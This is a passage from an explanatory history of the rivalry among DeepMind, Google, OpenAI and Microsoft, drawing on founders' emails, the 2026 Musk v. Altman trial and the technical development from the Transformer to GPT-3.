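These accounts also cast doubt on Eastwood's figure of $1.5 billion for Google's spending on DeepMind in 2019, since the lab's expenses that year came to less than $1 billion. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 record that a Google company waived £1.1 billion of loans and interest, or about $1.5 billion at the exchange rate ITPro used, so Eastwood's figure probably counts several years' debts as one year's spending.

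### Where the loop was weak

DeepMind lost about £1.4 billion in the five years to 2019. It needed only its owner's support to keep spending, while an independent company would have had to persuade investors. Business Insider reported that some of DeepMind's work saved Google money, such as improving the cooling of data centres. In 2020 DeepMind made its first profit, £43.8 million, after its revenue more than tripled to £826 million. Nearly all its customers were other Alphabet companies, and ITPro mentions a suspicion of creative accounting, so the profit is weak evidence that the research had begun to pay for itself.

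Google's size also helped it less when its AI groups did not work together. Sutskever wrote in his email that he had heard DeepMind rented 5,000 GPUs from Google Brain for AlphaGo, and that heavy use at Google Brain cut into what DeepMind's researchers could run. The groups also duplicated each other's work. By 2022 DeepMind had trained the large language models Gopher and Chinchilla, and other Google researchers had trained PaLM. Google could have pooled the staff and chips for one larger attempt. DeepMind also spent years asking for more legal independence, until Google ended the talks in 2021.

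The weakest part of the loop was turning research into products. Google's researchers invented the transformer, but the company was cautious about releasing chatbots based on it. According to the review of Mallaby's book, strategy was partly to blame, because Google's founders understood the future of AI better than Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, but were not active enough in the company to offset his focus on the nearer term. Around 2019, DeepMind also underestimated how much language models would improve simply by getting bigger. Google's profits gave it the means to test that idea before anyone else, but its leaders would have had to decide that the test justified using the chips.

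Money was still an advantage in 2026. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) argued in March that Google DeepMind had a rich parent to fund it, while OpenAI and Anthropic still had to look for funding. But the money did not keep people from leaving. Sen (2026), in *The end of an era at Google DeepMind*, reports that on 5 August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took charge and now reports directly to Pichai. Jeff Dean, who had helped start Google Brain, and several other senior researchers announced their departures the same day. Three current employees and one former employee told Sen's colleague Beatrice Nolan about delayed models and an internal fight over defence contracts, which had left insiders wondering whether Google had lost its way.

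## Why OpenAI's founders wanted a rival to Google

OpenAI's founders believed that someone would build AGI whatever they did, that Google would probably be first, and that this would put too much power in one company's hands. They said so in emails to one another from 2015 onwards, many of which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The same emails show that some of them also wanted control of the new lab, and that money influenced their decisions. The record is incomplete because lawyers for the two sides chose most of the documents.

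### The plan of 2015

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that his firm, Y Combinator, start a "Manhattan Project for AI", named after the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

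Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. The lab would try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because a future in which many people had such power seemed safest to him. Although he wanted to spread that power widely, he proposed that five people govern the lab: himself and four billionaires, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The five would use the technology for the good of the world, and decide what that meant when it was unclear. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

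In an email exhibit published by The Verge, Altman also proposed a safety board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, with himself and Musk as its first members. In November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released technology that might endanger humanity.

Google's size also affected how the founders presented the lab. When Brockman drafted an announcement with a budget of $100 million, Musk said this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not give. He gave $38 million in the first years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

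On 8 December Musk sent Altman an opening for the launch statement. It promised to spread AI technology as broadly as possible, so that the power of digital intelligence would not be "overly concentrated". In a shorter version, Altman wrote that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". Neither draft mentioned Google. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent, so the drafts partly reflect what they thought researchers would like to hear.

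Altman's May email is better evidence of motive because he wrote it in private, before there was a lab to promote. But he was seeking support from Elon Musk, who had already tried to stop Google from acquiring DeepMind, so Altman had reason to stress the danger of Google dominating AI.

### Musk's quarrel with Larry Page

Musk told the court in April 2026 that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Musk dated the conversation to 2015 (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and decided on an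 open-source nonprofit.

This is one side's recollection of a private friendship, and Roytburg's report includes no reply from Page. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the story "oft-told". Cade Metz and colleagues gave it some support in *The New York Times* in December 2023, when they described such an argument at a July 2015 party for Musk's birthday. More than 30 guests were there, and some gathered round to listen.

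Musk accepted Altman's plan on 24 June, so a quarrel in July would have come too late to be the reason for it. Isaacson's biography puts the quarrel in 2013, which fits Musk's attempt to buy DeepMind, but in that case Musk waited more than a year, and it was Altman who proposed the lab. Musk and Page may well have argued more than once. Their disagreement helps explain why Musk was willing to pay for a rival to Google, but OpenAI was probably not founded because of a single insult.

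Musk also testified that Page stopped speaking to him for another reason, which was that he had recruited Sutskever from Google.

### The argument in premises

The founders never set out their case formally, but their emails contain all the parts of an argument for starting a lab:

1. Someone will build AGI, whether or not we take part.
2. Without a new competitor, Google will probably build it first.
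3. That would be worse than someone else building it first.
4. A new lab would improve the outcome and not merely add a competitor.

The argument depends heavily on the last premise. Someone could accept the other three and still think a second lab would only make everyone hurry.

**AGI was coming anyway.** Altman had good grounds to think that nobody could stop AI, because several rich companies had put money into deep learning since the ImageNet result of 2012. But a lab that cannot prevent AGI can still bring it forward by some years, leaving less time to make it safe. The founders also did not treat the future as fixed. Altman was preparing an open letter on regulation in the same months, and Axios reports that Musk testified that he met President Obama in 2015 to explain his fears.

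The founders also thought they had little time. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that computers might be fast enough for AGI in as little as four years, and that researchers would find the right algorithm two to four years after that. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" and chatbots to be convincing by 2020. Robotics was not solved by then, and convincing chatbots arrived about two years later. Such forecasts made joining the race seem more urgent than it was.

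**Google would be first.** Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Google did have a large lead, but counts of papers and researchers show that much of the talent was elsewhere.

His estimates at the time were more careful. In an email of 19 February 2016, he wrote that the chance of DeepMind creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years but might not pass 50%. He added that he had found it far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, so his estimates of DeepMind's strength were partly a deliberate precaution.

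In a December 2018 email, Elon Musk gave OpenAI a 0% chance of being relevant next to DeepMind and Google unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He also wrote that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis", according to PC Gamer, which quotes the email without the earlier redactions. Altman was worried too, and wrote in October 2020 that OpenAI could not come close to matching DeepMind without many billions of dollars, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026).

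OpenAI went on to train the largest known model of its time, so Google's lead was less secure than Musk thought. But this does not refute the premise, which is about what would have happened without OpenAI. In that case, Google would probably still have been the favourite, though it might have taken longer because it was cautious about releasing chatbots.

### Was Google the wrong owner?

The founders had several reasons for not wanting Google to win. Musk complained that Page did not care enough whether humans survived. Another objection was to companies in general. Evidence at the trial showed Musk and Altman agreeing in 2015 to build AI more responsibly than the profit-driven companies of Page, Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports.

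Musk also feared Hassabis himself. On 22 February 2016, in reply to a question about pay, he wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought a DeepMind win would be very bad news because of the lab's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and he told Brockman to spend whatever it took to hire the best people. According to AI Directory, Brockman later testified that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis and had once asked over dinner whether Hassabis was evil.

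None of these messages describes anything Hassabis had done to seek power over the world. Nando de Freitas, who reported to him at DeepMind, called most of the claims about the lab "absolute rubbish" in The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). He said DeepMind's researchers were simply scientists who wanted to understand intelligence and do good with it. DeepMind had let OpenAI's leaders into its labs, and he accused them of abusing that openness. Although de Freitas was defending his former employer, he had first-hand knowledge of the lab.

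DeepMind's founders had worried about the dangers of AI before OpenAI existed. In a 2011 interview, cofounder Shane Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered virus. When the founders sold the lab to Google in 2014, they insisted that Google set up a board to oversee ethics and safety and that it not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes.

The board achieved little. Metz and colleagues report that it met only once, in August 2015 at SpaceX, with Musk taking part. By then Musk had agreed to help Altman start a competitor. Hassabis and his colleagues could reasonably have felt that Musk had heard their plans as an adviser and then used his money against them.

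DeepMind's founders were also losing confidence in Google. According to Metz and colleagues, they tried to break away in 2017, and Google responded by giving them and their staff higher pay and more shares. They stayed but kept negotiating for autonomy until Google ended the talks in 2021. *The Wall Street Journal* reported then that the founders had wanted, among other ideas, a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build.

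That is very close to what OpenAI's founders believed. DeepMind's attempt to leave shows that the fear of Google as an owner was better founded than the fear of Hassabis, although Musk and his colleagues often treated them as one. Hassabis was trying to place his own lab under outside control, and Google refused to give up control when the people who understood the technology best asked it to.

### Would an open lab make AI safer?

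The founders' main answer to concentrated power was to give many people access to AI. In March 2016 Brockman prepared a reply for a fact-checker at *Wired* and sent it to Musk for approval. He wrote that many AI agents with about the same abilities could keep any one bad actor in check. He added that he would not claim to have all the answers.

Hassabis had already objected to this in an email to Musk on 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch. He was responding to interviews in which OpenAI's founders had praised open-source AI, meaning AI whose code anyone may use and change. He warned that openness would not magically solve the safety problem, that there were good arguments that the approach was "actually very dangerous", and that it might increase the risk to the world. He linked to "Should AI Be Open?", a December 2015 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Internal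 Tech Emails published the exhibit that names Hassabis as the sender.

Alexander's argument rests on two assumptions. The first is a hard takeoff, in which an AI goes from below human level to far above it so quickly that nobody else can catch up. The second is that a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. A careful developer then needs a head start, because it must spend time on safety work that a careless one can skip. Publishing everything removes that head start, so the careless developer is likely to finish first. Brockman's balance of power would not help, since the first system to take off would have no equals to restrain it. Alexander noted that Musk himself had compared AI's danger to that of nuclear weapons, which nobody wants to make open source.

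If AI improves gradually, the argument is much weaker. Many groups would have systems of similar strength at each stage, and they would have time to learn from accidents.

Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He accepted that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe system. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still favored sharing for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's email.

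Sutskever's reply addresses the danger of publishing, but it gives up the founders' main protection against concentrated power when that protection would matter most. If OpenAI kept its strongest systems to itself, the world would have to trust the people who ran OpenAI. The reply also fits badly with Musk's testimony that he had wanted an open-source nonprofit. However, the founders did not keep the idea entirely private, since Brockman's draft for *Wired* also warned that it might later be better to delay sharing a dangerous technology.

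According to a *Verge* article reposted by Digitpatrox, Brockman told Musk some months after the Hassabis email that Google's policy staff wanted to talk. They feared that OpenAI would persuade the public that all closed-source AI was wrong. Hassabis's objection served Google's interests, but it could still be valid.

Sutskever also left out the risk that competition would make labs rush. A second lab can reduce a careful developer's head start by being close behind, even if it publishes nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a good outcome is 70% if Google builds AGI without a serious rival, and that OpenAI's better motives would raise this to 80% if it were first. If each lab were equally likely to win, the average would be 75%, so founding OpenAI would add five points. But if competition made both labs hurry and lowered both figures by eight points, the average would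 be 67%, which is worse than leaving Google without a rival.

In their emails of 2015 and 2016, the founders discuss who should win the AI race far more than the harm a race might do. Later, in March 2019, Altman sent Musk a draft announcement saying OpenAI would be willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, to avoid a race that made it hard to put safety first.

### The dispute over control in 2017

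By the summer of 2017 the founders thought that building AGI would cost more than a nonprofit could raise, and they discussed creating a for-profit company. They then had to decide who would control it. On 28 August Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk, reported to him that Sutskever and Brockman seemed to have one firm condition: an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI.

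Musk wanted a majority of the shares. Brockman told Zilis in early September that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding between 50% and 60%. On 13 September Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He planned a board of 12 members, or more likely 16 if it was going to decide the fate of the world. At that size he would have a quarter of the influence, which he called his minimum comfort level.

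A week later Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman a letter with the subject "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, so they argued that it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. He had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but the negotiations had shown them how important absolute control was to him. He had even insisted on being chief executive while saying he hated the job.

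Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said they could leave and do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying.

The letter is good evidence that its two writers meant what they said about concentrated power, because they applied the principle to their main funder and risked losing him. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions, and that they had not pushed harder on control because they thought their shares were good enough.

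They also had doubts about Altman. They did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and noted that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

OpenAI's account of these talks, *The truth Elon left out* (2026), says that Musk wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, that he believed he needed and deserved a majority stake, and that he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. OpenAI wrote it for use against Musk in a lawsuit and chose which notes to print.

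But some of the notes are damaging to OpenAI. In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his journal that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk and turning it into a for-profit company without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI says that Brockman was considering Musk's terms for staying a nonprofit, that he and Sutskever never accepted them, and that nobody lied to Musk.

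Musk then argued for merging OpenAI into Tesla. In the January 2018 email that overstated Google's share of research, Karpathy also suggested that Tesla could be OpenAI's "cash cow" and that OpenAI's expertise could speed up Tesla's work on self-driving cars. When Musk forwarded it, he added that Tesla was the only path that could hope to "hold a candle to Google". He may have been right about the money, but a merger would also have favoured his own company. Sutskever and Brockman had pointed out the previous September that Tesla's duty to maximise returns for its shareholders did not fit OpenAI's mission. The others refused the merger, and Musk left OpenAI's board in February.

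The founders' fear of Google still seems to have been sincere. They expressed it in private for years, and Musk gave tens of millions of dollars to an organisation that could not pay him a return. That fear explains why he wanted a strong competitor, but not why he insisted on owning more than half of it. However, a person who thinks that AGI will decide the future, and who trusts his own judgement above other people's, has a sincere reason to want control of it, so it is hard to separate Musk's concern for humanity from his ambition.

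### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court on 5 August 2024, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. He began with 26 claims, of which four were still due for trial against the OpenAI defendants in April 2026, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). The court eventually decided two of these. Breach of charitable trust was the claim that Altman and Brockman had used money given for a charitable purpose for something else, and unjust enrichment was the claim that they had unfairly profited from doing so. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach.

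Musk asked the court to remove Altman, undo OpenAI's restructuring, and award $150 billion in damages, which he wanted to go to charity. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk had known this. In his opening statement, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and had "sour grapes".

The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 28 April and lasted three weeks. According to AP, Altman testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. His testimony agrees with the letter of September 2017, although he was now using the argument to explain why he had resisted Musk. He also argued that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on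 trial* (2026).

Both sides had to answer questions about money. Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Musk argued that the only way to keep AI from killing everyone was to keep it away from people who wanted to make money from it, then acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, was a for-profit. After two weeks, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. OpenAI Leaves Both Sides Bruised* (2026) described both as giving up the "moral high ground". When the founders discussed a for-profit in 2017, Musk had said it was vital not to lose the moral high ground, and a few months later Brockman told him it was their biggest tool.

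The court did not examine whether Google's lead had been dangerous or whether OpenAI had made the world safer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers made clear early in the trial that she did not want a debate about the dangers of AI.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, including the one against Microsoft. The Free Press Journal gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Counted back from August 2024, those limits meant that any harm had to date from after August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) lists these cut-offs and a third, November 2021, which probably applied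 to Microsoft, since Musk added it to the case in November 2024.

Musk said he understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, but the emails show he knew about the for-profit company much earlier. Altman sent him the draft announcement on 6 March 2019, and five days later Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the company. As Musk argued, knowing that the company existed is not quite the same as knowing that it had harmed the charity, but the jury did not accept that he had learned of the harm recently enough for his claim to be in time.

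The verdict therefore left open whether the founders had made a binding promise and whether Altman and Brockman had broken it. Musk said he would appeal, and wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when the time limit ran out was a question of fact. She said there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

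## How OpenAI obtained the money, ideas and people to compete

OpenAI opened in December 2015 with about ten researchers and engineers and far less money than Google. It recruited well from the start, partly because it offered people a cause. It took many of its ideas from published research, including Google's. Money was the hardest to get. Donations could not pay for the computing the founders thought they needed, so in 2019 the lab turned to Microsoft, whose executives had their own worries about Google.

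### Hiring against DeepMind and Facebook

On 11 December 2015, the day of the launch, Altman wrote to Musk that he had just heard that DeepMind planned to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day. He said DeepMind's people had been cornering researchers at the NeurIPS conference, and he suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given a solid yes, and offered to phone anyone who was wavering. Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word.

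Altman did not name his source, but OpenAI acted on the warning. The day after the launch, it raised each founding employee's salary from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each of them to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers. Brockman described this to Musk in an email on 21 February 2016 that also listed what other companies were paying.

| Researcher | Annual pay or offer elsewhere |
|---|---|
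| John Schulman | $250,000 from DeepMind, which he thought he could raise to $300,000 |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 at Google, $600,000 of it in shares |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 at Facebook, much of it in shares |
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million from Facebook, offered verbally |

OpenAI's standard offer to new staff was a salary of $175,000 and a yearly bonus of $125,000, which they could take as shares in Y Combinator or SpaceX. Tulloch would have earned less than two fifths of his Facebook pay. Goodfellow's proposed salary of $275,000 was higher than his cash pay at Google, but it came with a much smaller package of shares. Schulman's salary at OpenAI was about what DeepMind had offered him.

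Musk thought DeepMind would beat them if they did not hire the best people, so he told Brockman to offer more. The lab's tax filing for 2016 shows that it paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million that year, and Goodfellow more than $800,000 although he joined only in March. Sutskever told *The New York Times* in 2018 that he had turned down offers several times as large as OpenAI's.

Some of OpenAI's first researchers accepted less money than they could have earned elsewhere. Zaremba told *Wired* in 2016 that the enormous offers had put him off, because they seemed meant to stop OpenAI from starting as much as to hire him. Brockman had hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group that worked with everyone, which he thought was the best way to become a leading lab. Researchers at OpenAI could also publish their work and join a small team of people they admired.

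Recruiting people to a cause costs little, but it works only on those who believe in it, and they do not always stay. Goodfellow went back to Google in 2017. When OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019, it said one reason was to offer staff shares like those start-ups offer.

### What the Transformer made possible

Most earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time, carrying forward a summary of what they had read. The summary tended to lose information about words from much earlier. The method also wasted much of the power of GPUs, because each word had to be processed before the next could begin.

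In June 2017 eight researchers, all but one of them Google employees at the time, published *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer. Their network looks at all the words together and works out how much each one matters to each of the others. Take the sentence "The cup fell off the table and it broke". To interpret "it", the network gives every word a score for relevance, using numbers it has learned in training. Suppose "cup" scores 3, "table" 1 and "fell" 0, and ignore the rest. The network turns each score *s* into a weight with the formula

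weight = eˢ ÷ (the sum of eˢ over all the words)

Here e is about 2.718, so the three terms are 20.1, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their total of 23.8 gives weights of 84%, 11% and 4%. The network then mixes information from the three words in those proportions, so its representation of "it" comes mostly from "cup". It repeats this in many layers, with different scores in each. During training it can do the calculation for every word in a passage at once, which makes it practical to train on far more text.

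"Attention Is All You Need" was about translation, and its best model took three and a half days to train on eight GPUs. A lab of OpenAI's size could easily afford that.

### From the Transformer to GPT and BERT

Alec Radford and his colleagues at OpenAI published the first GPT (generative pre-trained transformer) model in June 2018. They took the half of Google's Transformer that writes the translation and trained it to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books. Nobody had to label the text, because the right answer was already in the book. They then trained the model a little more on each of several tasks, such as answering questions. Other researchers had already tried training on unlabeled text first, so OpenAI's contribution was to combine that idea with the Transformer.

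Google published BERT four months later. Google hid about 15% of the words in a passage and trained the network to guess them from the words on both sides. Seeing both sides helps a model work out what a sentence means, which is useful for matching a search query to a web page. It is less useful for writing, because the later words don't exist yet.

OpenAI kept training its models to predict the next word and made them much larger. GPT had 117 million parameters, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019 and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers also published measurements of how a language model's error falls as training compute grows. When the other training choices were made well, the error was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cut the error by about 11%. That is a small gain for a lot of money, but the researchers found no sign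 of it stopping at the sizes they tried. The gain was also predictable, so OpenAI could estimate what a bigger model would achieve before paying for it.

The lab got the Transformer by reading about it, since it had hired none of the authors when it built GPT-3. Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI in 2021. The other seven left Google for companies of their own:

- Illia Polosukhin co-founded what became the cryptocurrency company NEAR.
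- Aidan Gomez, an intern at Google when he worked on the paper, co-founded the language model company Cohere.
- Noam Shazeer co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. Google brought him back in 2024 through a deal that press reports valued at $2.7 billion.
- Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar co-founded Adept and later Essential AI.
- Jakob Uszkoreit co-founded Inceptive, which applies AI to the design of medicines.
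- Llion Jones co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo.

### Karpathy's warning about helping Google for free

Google and OpenAI could each benefit from the other's research. In a January 2018 email to Musk, Karpathy warned that if OpenAI could not seriously compete but kept publishing, it might make things worse by helping Google "for free". He reasoned that Google could easily copy any advance and use it at a scale OpenAI could not match.

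He had some evidence for this. The previous July, Sutskever had reported to Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles. A better example, BERT, came out nine months after the warning. The BERT paper acknowledged GPT as a forerunner and compared it with a version of BERT built to the same size for that purpose. On a standard set of language tests, the larger version of BERT scored 80.5 and GPT scored 72.8.

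But Karpathy's argument also applies to Google, which had published the Transformer that OpenAI used. A published idea helps any lab with the computers and engineers to use it. When Karpathy wrote, that was mainly Google, so open research by a small lab tended to strengthen the leader. Once OpenAI had enough computing power, it gained at least as much from Google's papers as Google did from OpenAI's.

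Karpathy also thought companies could use a published advance almost immediately. Microsoft took much longer to do so with BERT, and the delay became one of the reasons it invested in OpenAI.

### Why donations were not enough

OpenAI's first large supply of computing came from Microsoft in 2016. That September, Microsoft offered the lab $60 million of computing on Azure, its cloud service, for $10 million over three years. In return, OpenAI would try out Microsoft's software tools and "evangelize" them to other developers. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous. Within a few days, Altman had persuaded Microsoft to drop the requirement to promote its tools and to let either side end the deal at any time.

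OpenAI soon needed more money. Sutskever explained to Musk in 2017 that until recently nobody could make many GPUs work together on one experiment, so Google could run more experiments than a university but not much larger ones. Then Facebook researchers trained an ImageNet model on 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency. A company with thousands of chips could now run experiments that were too large for a small lab. Sutskever and Brockman thought the data centre they needed would alone cost about $100 million.

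Altman asked Microsoft for more computing, worth "something like $300 million at Azure list prices", according to Windows Central. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in August 2017 that the deal would make sense only if it brought in at least $500 million in extra revenue. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, worried that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon" and criticise Azure on the way out, but was not sure this risk alone justified the price. Microsoft's executives were still sceptical in January 2018, Sherwood News reports. At the time OpenAI was spending heavily on a program to play the video game *Dota 2*.

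Donations to OpenAI fell far short of the $1 billion its founders had announced. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman believed they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in gifts, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) cites OpenAI figures showing that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, or roughly $135 million in total. DeepMind's expenses in 2017 alone were about three times that total.

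The founders also considered selling digital tokens to the public, as many cryptocurrency ventures were doing. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers objected, and Musk refused to support the plan because he thought it would destroy the lab's credibility.

In the same January email, Karpathy wrote that a for-profit company could attract investment, but that building a product would take attention away from research and investors might push the lab in the wrong direction. He preferred Tesla as a source of funds. He thought attaching OpenAI to another large company, such as Apple or Amazon, would fail because the companies were too different. He saw no other source that might provide money on Google's scale within a decade.

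In a December 2018 email, Musk gave OpenAI a 0% chance of being relevant without a dramatic change in resources. He wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." OpenAI went on to raise billions, so its success does not show that he was wrong about the need for money, although people often quote his estimate as a failed prediction. He was wrong to think that only Tesla could provide the money.

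OpenAI's founders had created it as a counterweight to Google, but it had been renting Google's computers. Nine days before Musk sent that email, Altman had told him that he was working on a deal to move the lab's computing to Microsoft.

### A company with a limit on profits

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit's board. It called the company "capped-profit" because investors and employees could earn only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in. For the first round of investors the limit was 100 times. If a $10 million investment grew to $3 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit.

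Very few investments return 100 times the money, and below that limit OpenAI's backers would profit as they would from any other start-up. The limit was meant for the case where the lab built AGI and became more valuable than any company in history. OpenAI said it expected to set lower limits in later rounds.

Other rules gave the nonprofit a good deal of legal power over the company. The company's first duty was to OpenAI's charter, its 2018 statement of principles, even if investors lost money. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the shares if safety required it. But these rules could not make the lab less dependent on whoever paid for its computers.

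When Scott, of OpenAI's future partner Microsoft, heard of the plan in March 2018, he asked in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about it, GeekWire reports. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort to gather talent so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Musk's lawyers used the email at the 2026 trial to argue that Microsoft had known OpenAI was abandoning its nonprofit mission, and Scott had to testify about it.

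### Kevin Scott's email of June 2019

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an email that Scott sent to Nadella and Bill Gates on 12 June, helps explain why Microsoft was now willing to pay so much after hesitating over discounts. The email became public through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google, according to *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024), but much of it is still secret, including the last two of its four pages.

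Scott began by admitting that he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they were competing over which program could play games most impressively. He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. He then looked into the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models, and got "very, very worried".

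Scott's main example was the larger version of BERT, which has 340 million parameters. Google had published the design, so Microsoft had what Scott called the template, but it still took about six months to train its own copy because its infrastructure was inadequate. Google trained the original in four days on 64 TPU chips, according to its paper. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Microsoft spent much of its six months getting its systems to work at all. But they show that a published design leaves out much of what is needed to train a model. Microsoft also needed fast connections between its chips, software to divide the work among them, and engineers who had done such work before.

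Scott estimated that Google had had BERT for at least six months when Microsoft started trying to train it. Google therefore had a year to put BERT into products and move on to larger models while Microsoft was still learning to train it. He saw the results in Microsoft's tests of Google's products. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had just risen by 10 percentage points because of models like BERT, and Gmail's suggestions for finishing a sentence were getting "scarily good".

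He wrote that Microsoft had very smart people working on search, vision and speech, but that the core deep learning teams inside those groups were small and years of limited resources had limited their ambitions. Even with more money, they would have to learn how to work at a larger scale. He concluded that Microsoft was several years behind its competitors in the scale of its machine learning.

Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, the same day. He wrote that it explained "why I want us to do this" and why Microsoft would then make sure its infrastructure teams delivered. So he seems to have wanted the deal both to bring in OpenAI's models and to give Microsoft's engineers a demanding customer, which would force them to build the kind of systems Google already had.

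This is good evidence that worry about Google motivated the investment, because Scott was writing privately to his superiors just before the deal. That worry may not have been the only reason. Microsoft also competed with Amazon to sell cloud computing, and the 2017 emails show that it did not want to lose OpenAI to Amazon. The withheld passages may contain other reasons.

Nadella's plan worked quickly. Less than a year after Scott's email, OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on a GPU cluster that Microsoft provided. The model had about 500 times as many parameters as the copy of BERT that Microsoft had struggled to build.

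### Dependence on Microsoft

OpenAI's founders had wanted to stop one giant company from controlling AI, but they now relied on another, Microsoft, for money and computers. This gave Microsoft influence it had no formal right to. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed, nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Microsoft gained a non-voting seat on the board after the episode, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI ended Microsoft’s exclusivity today*.

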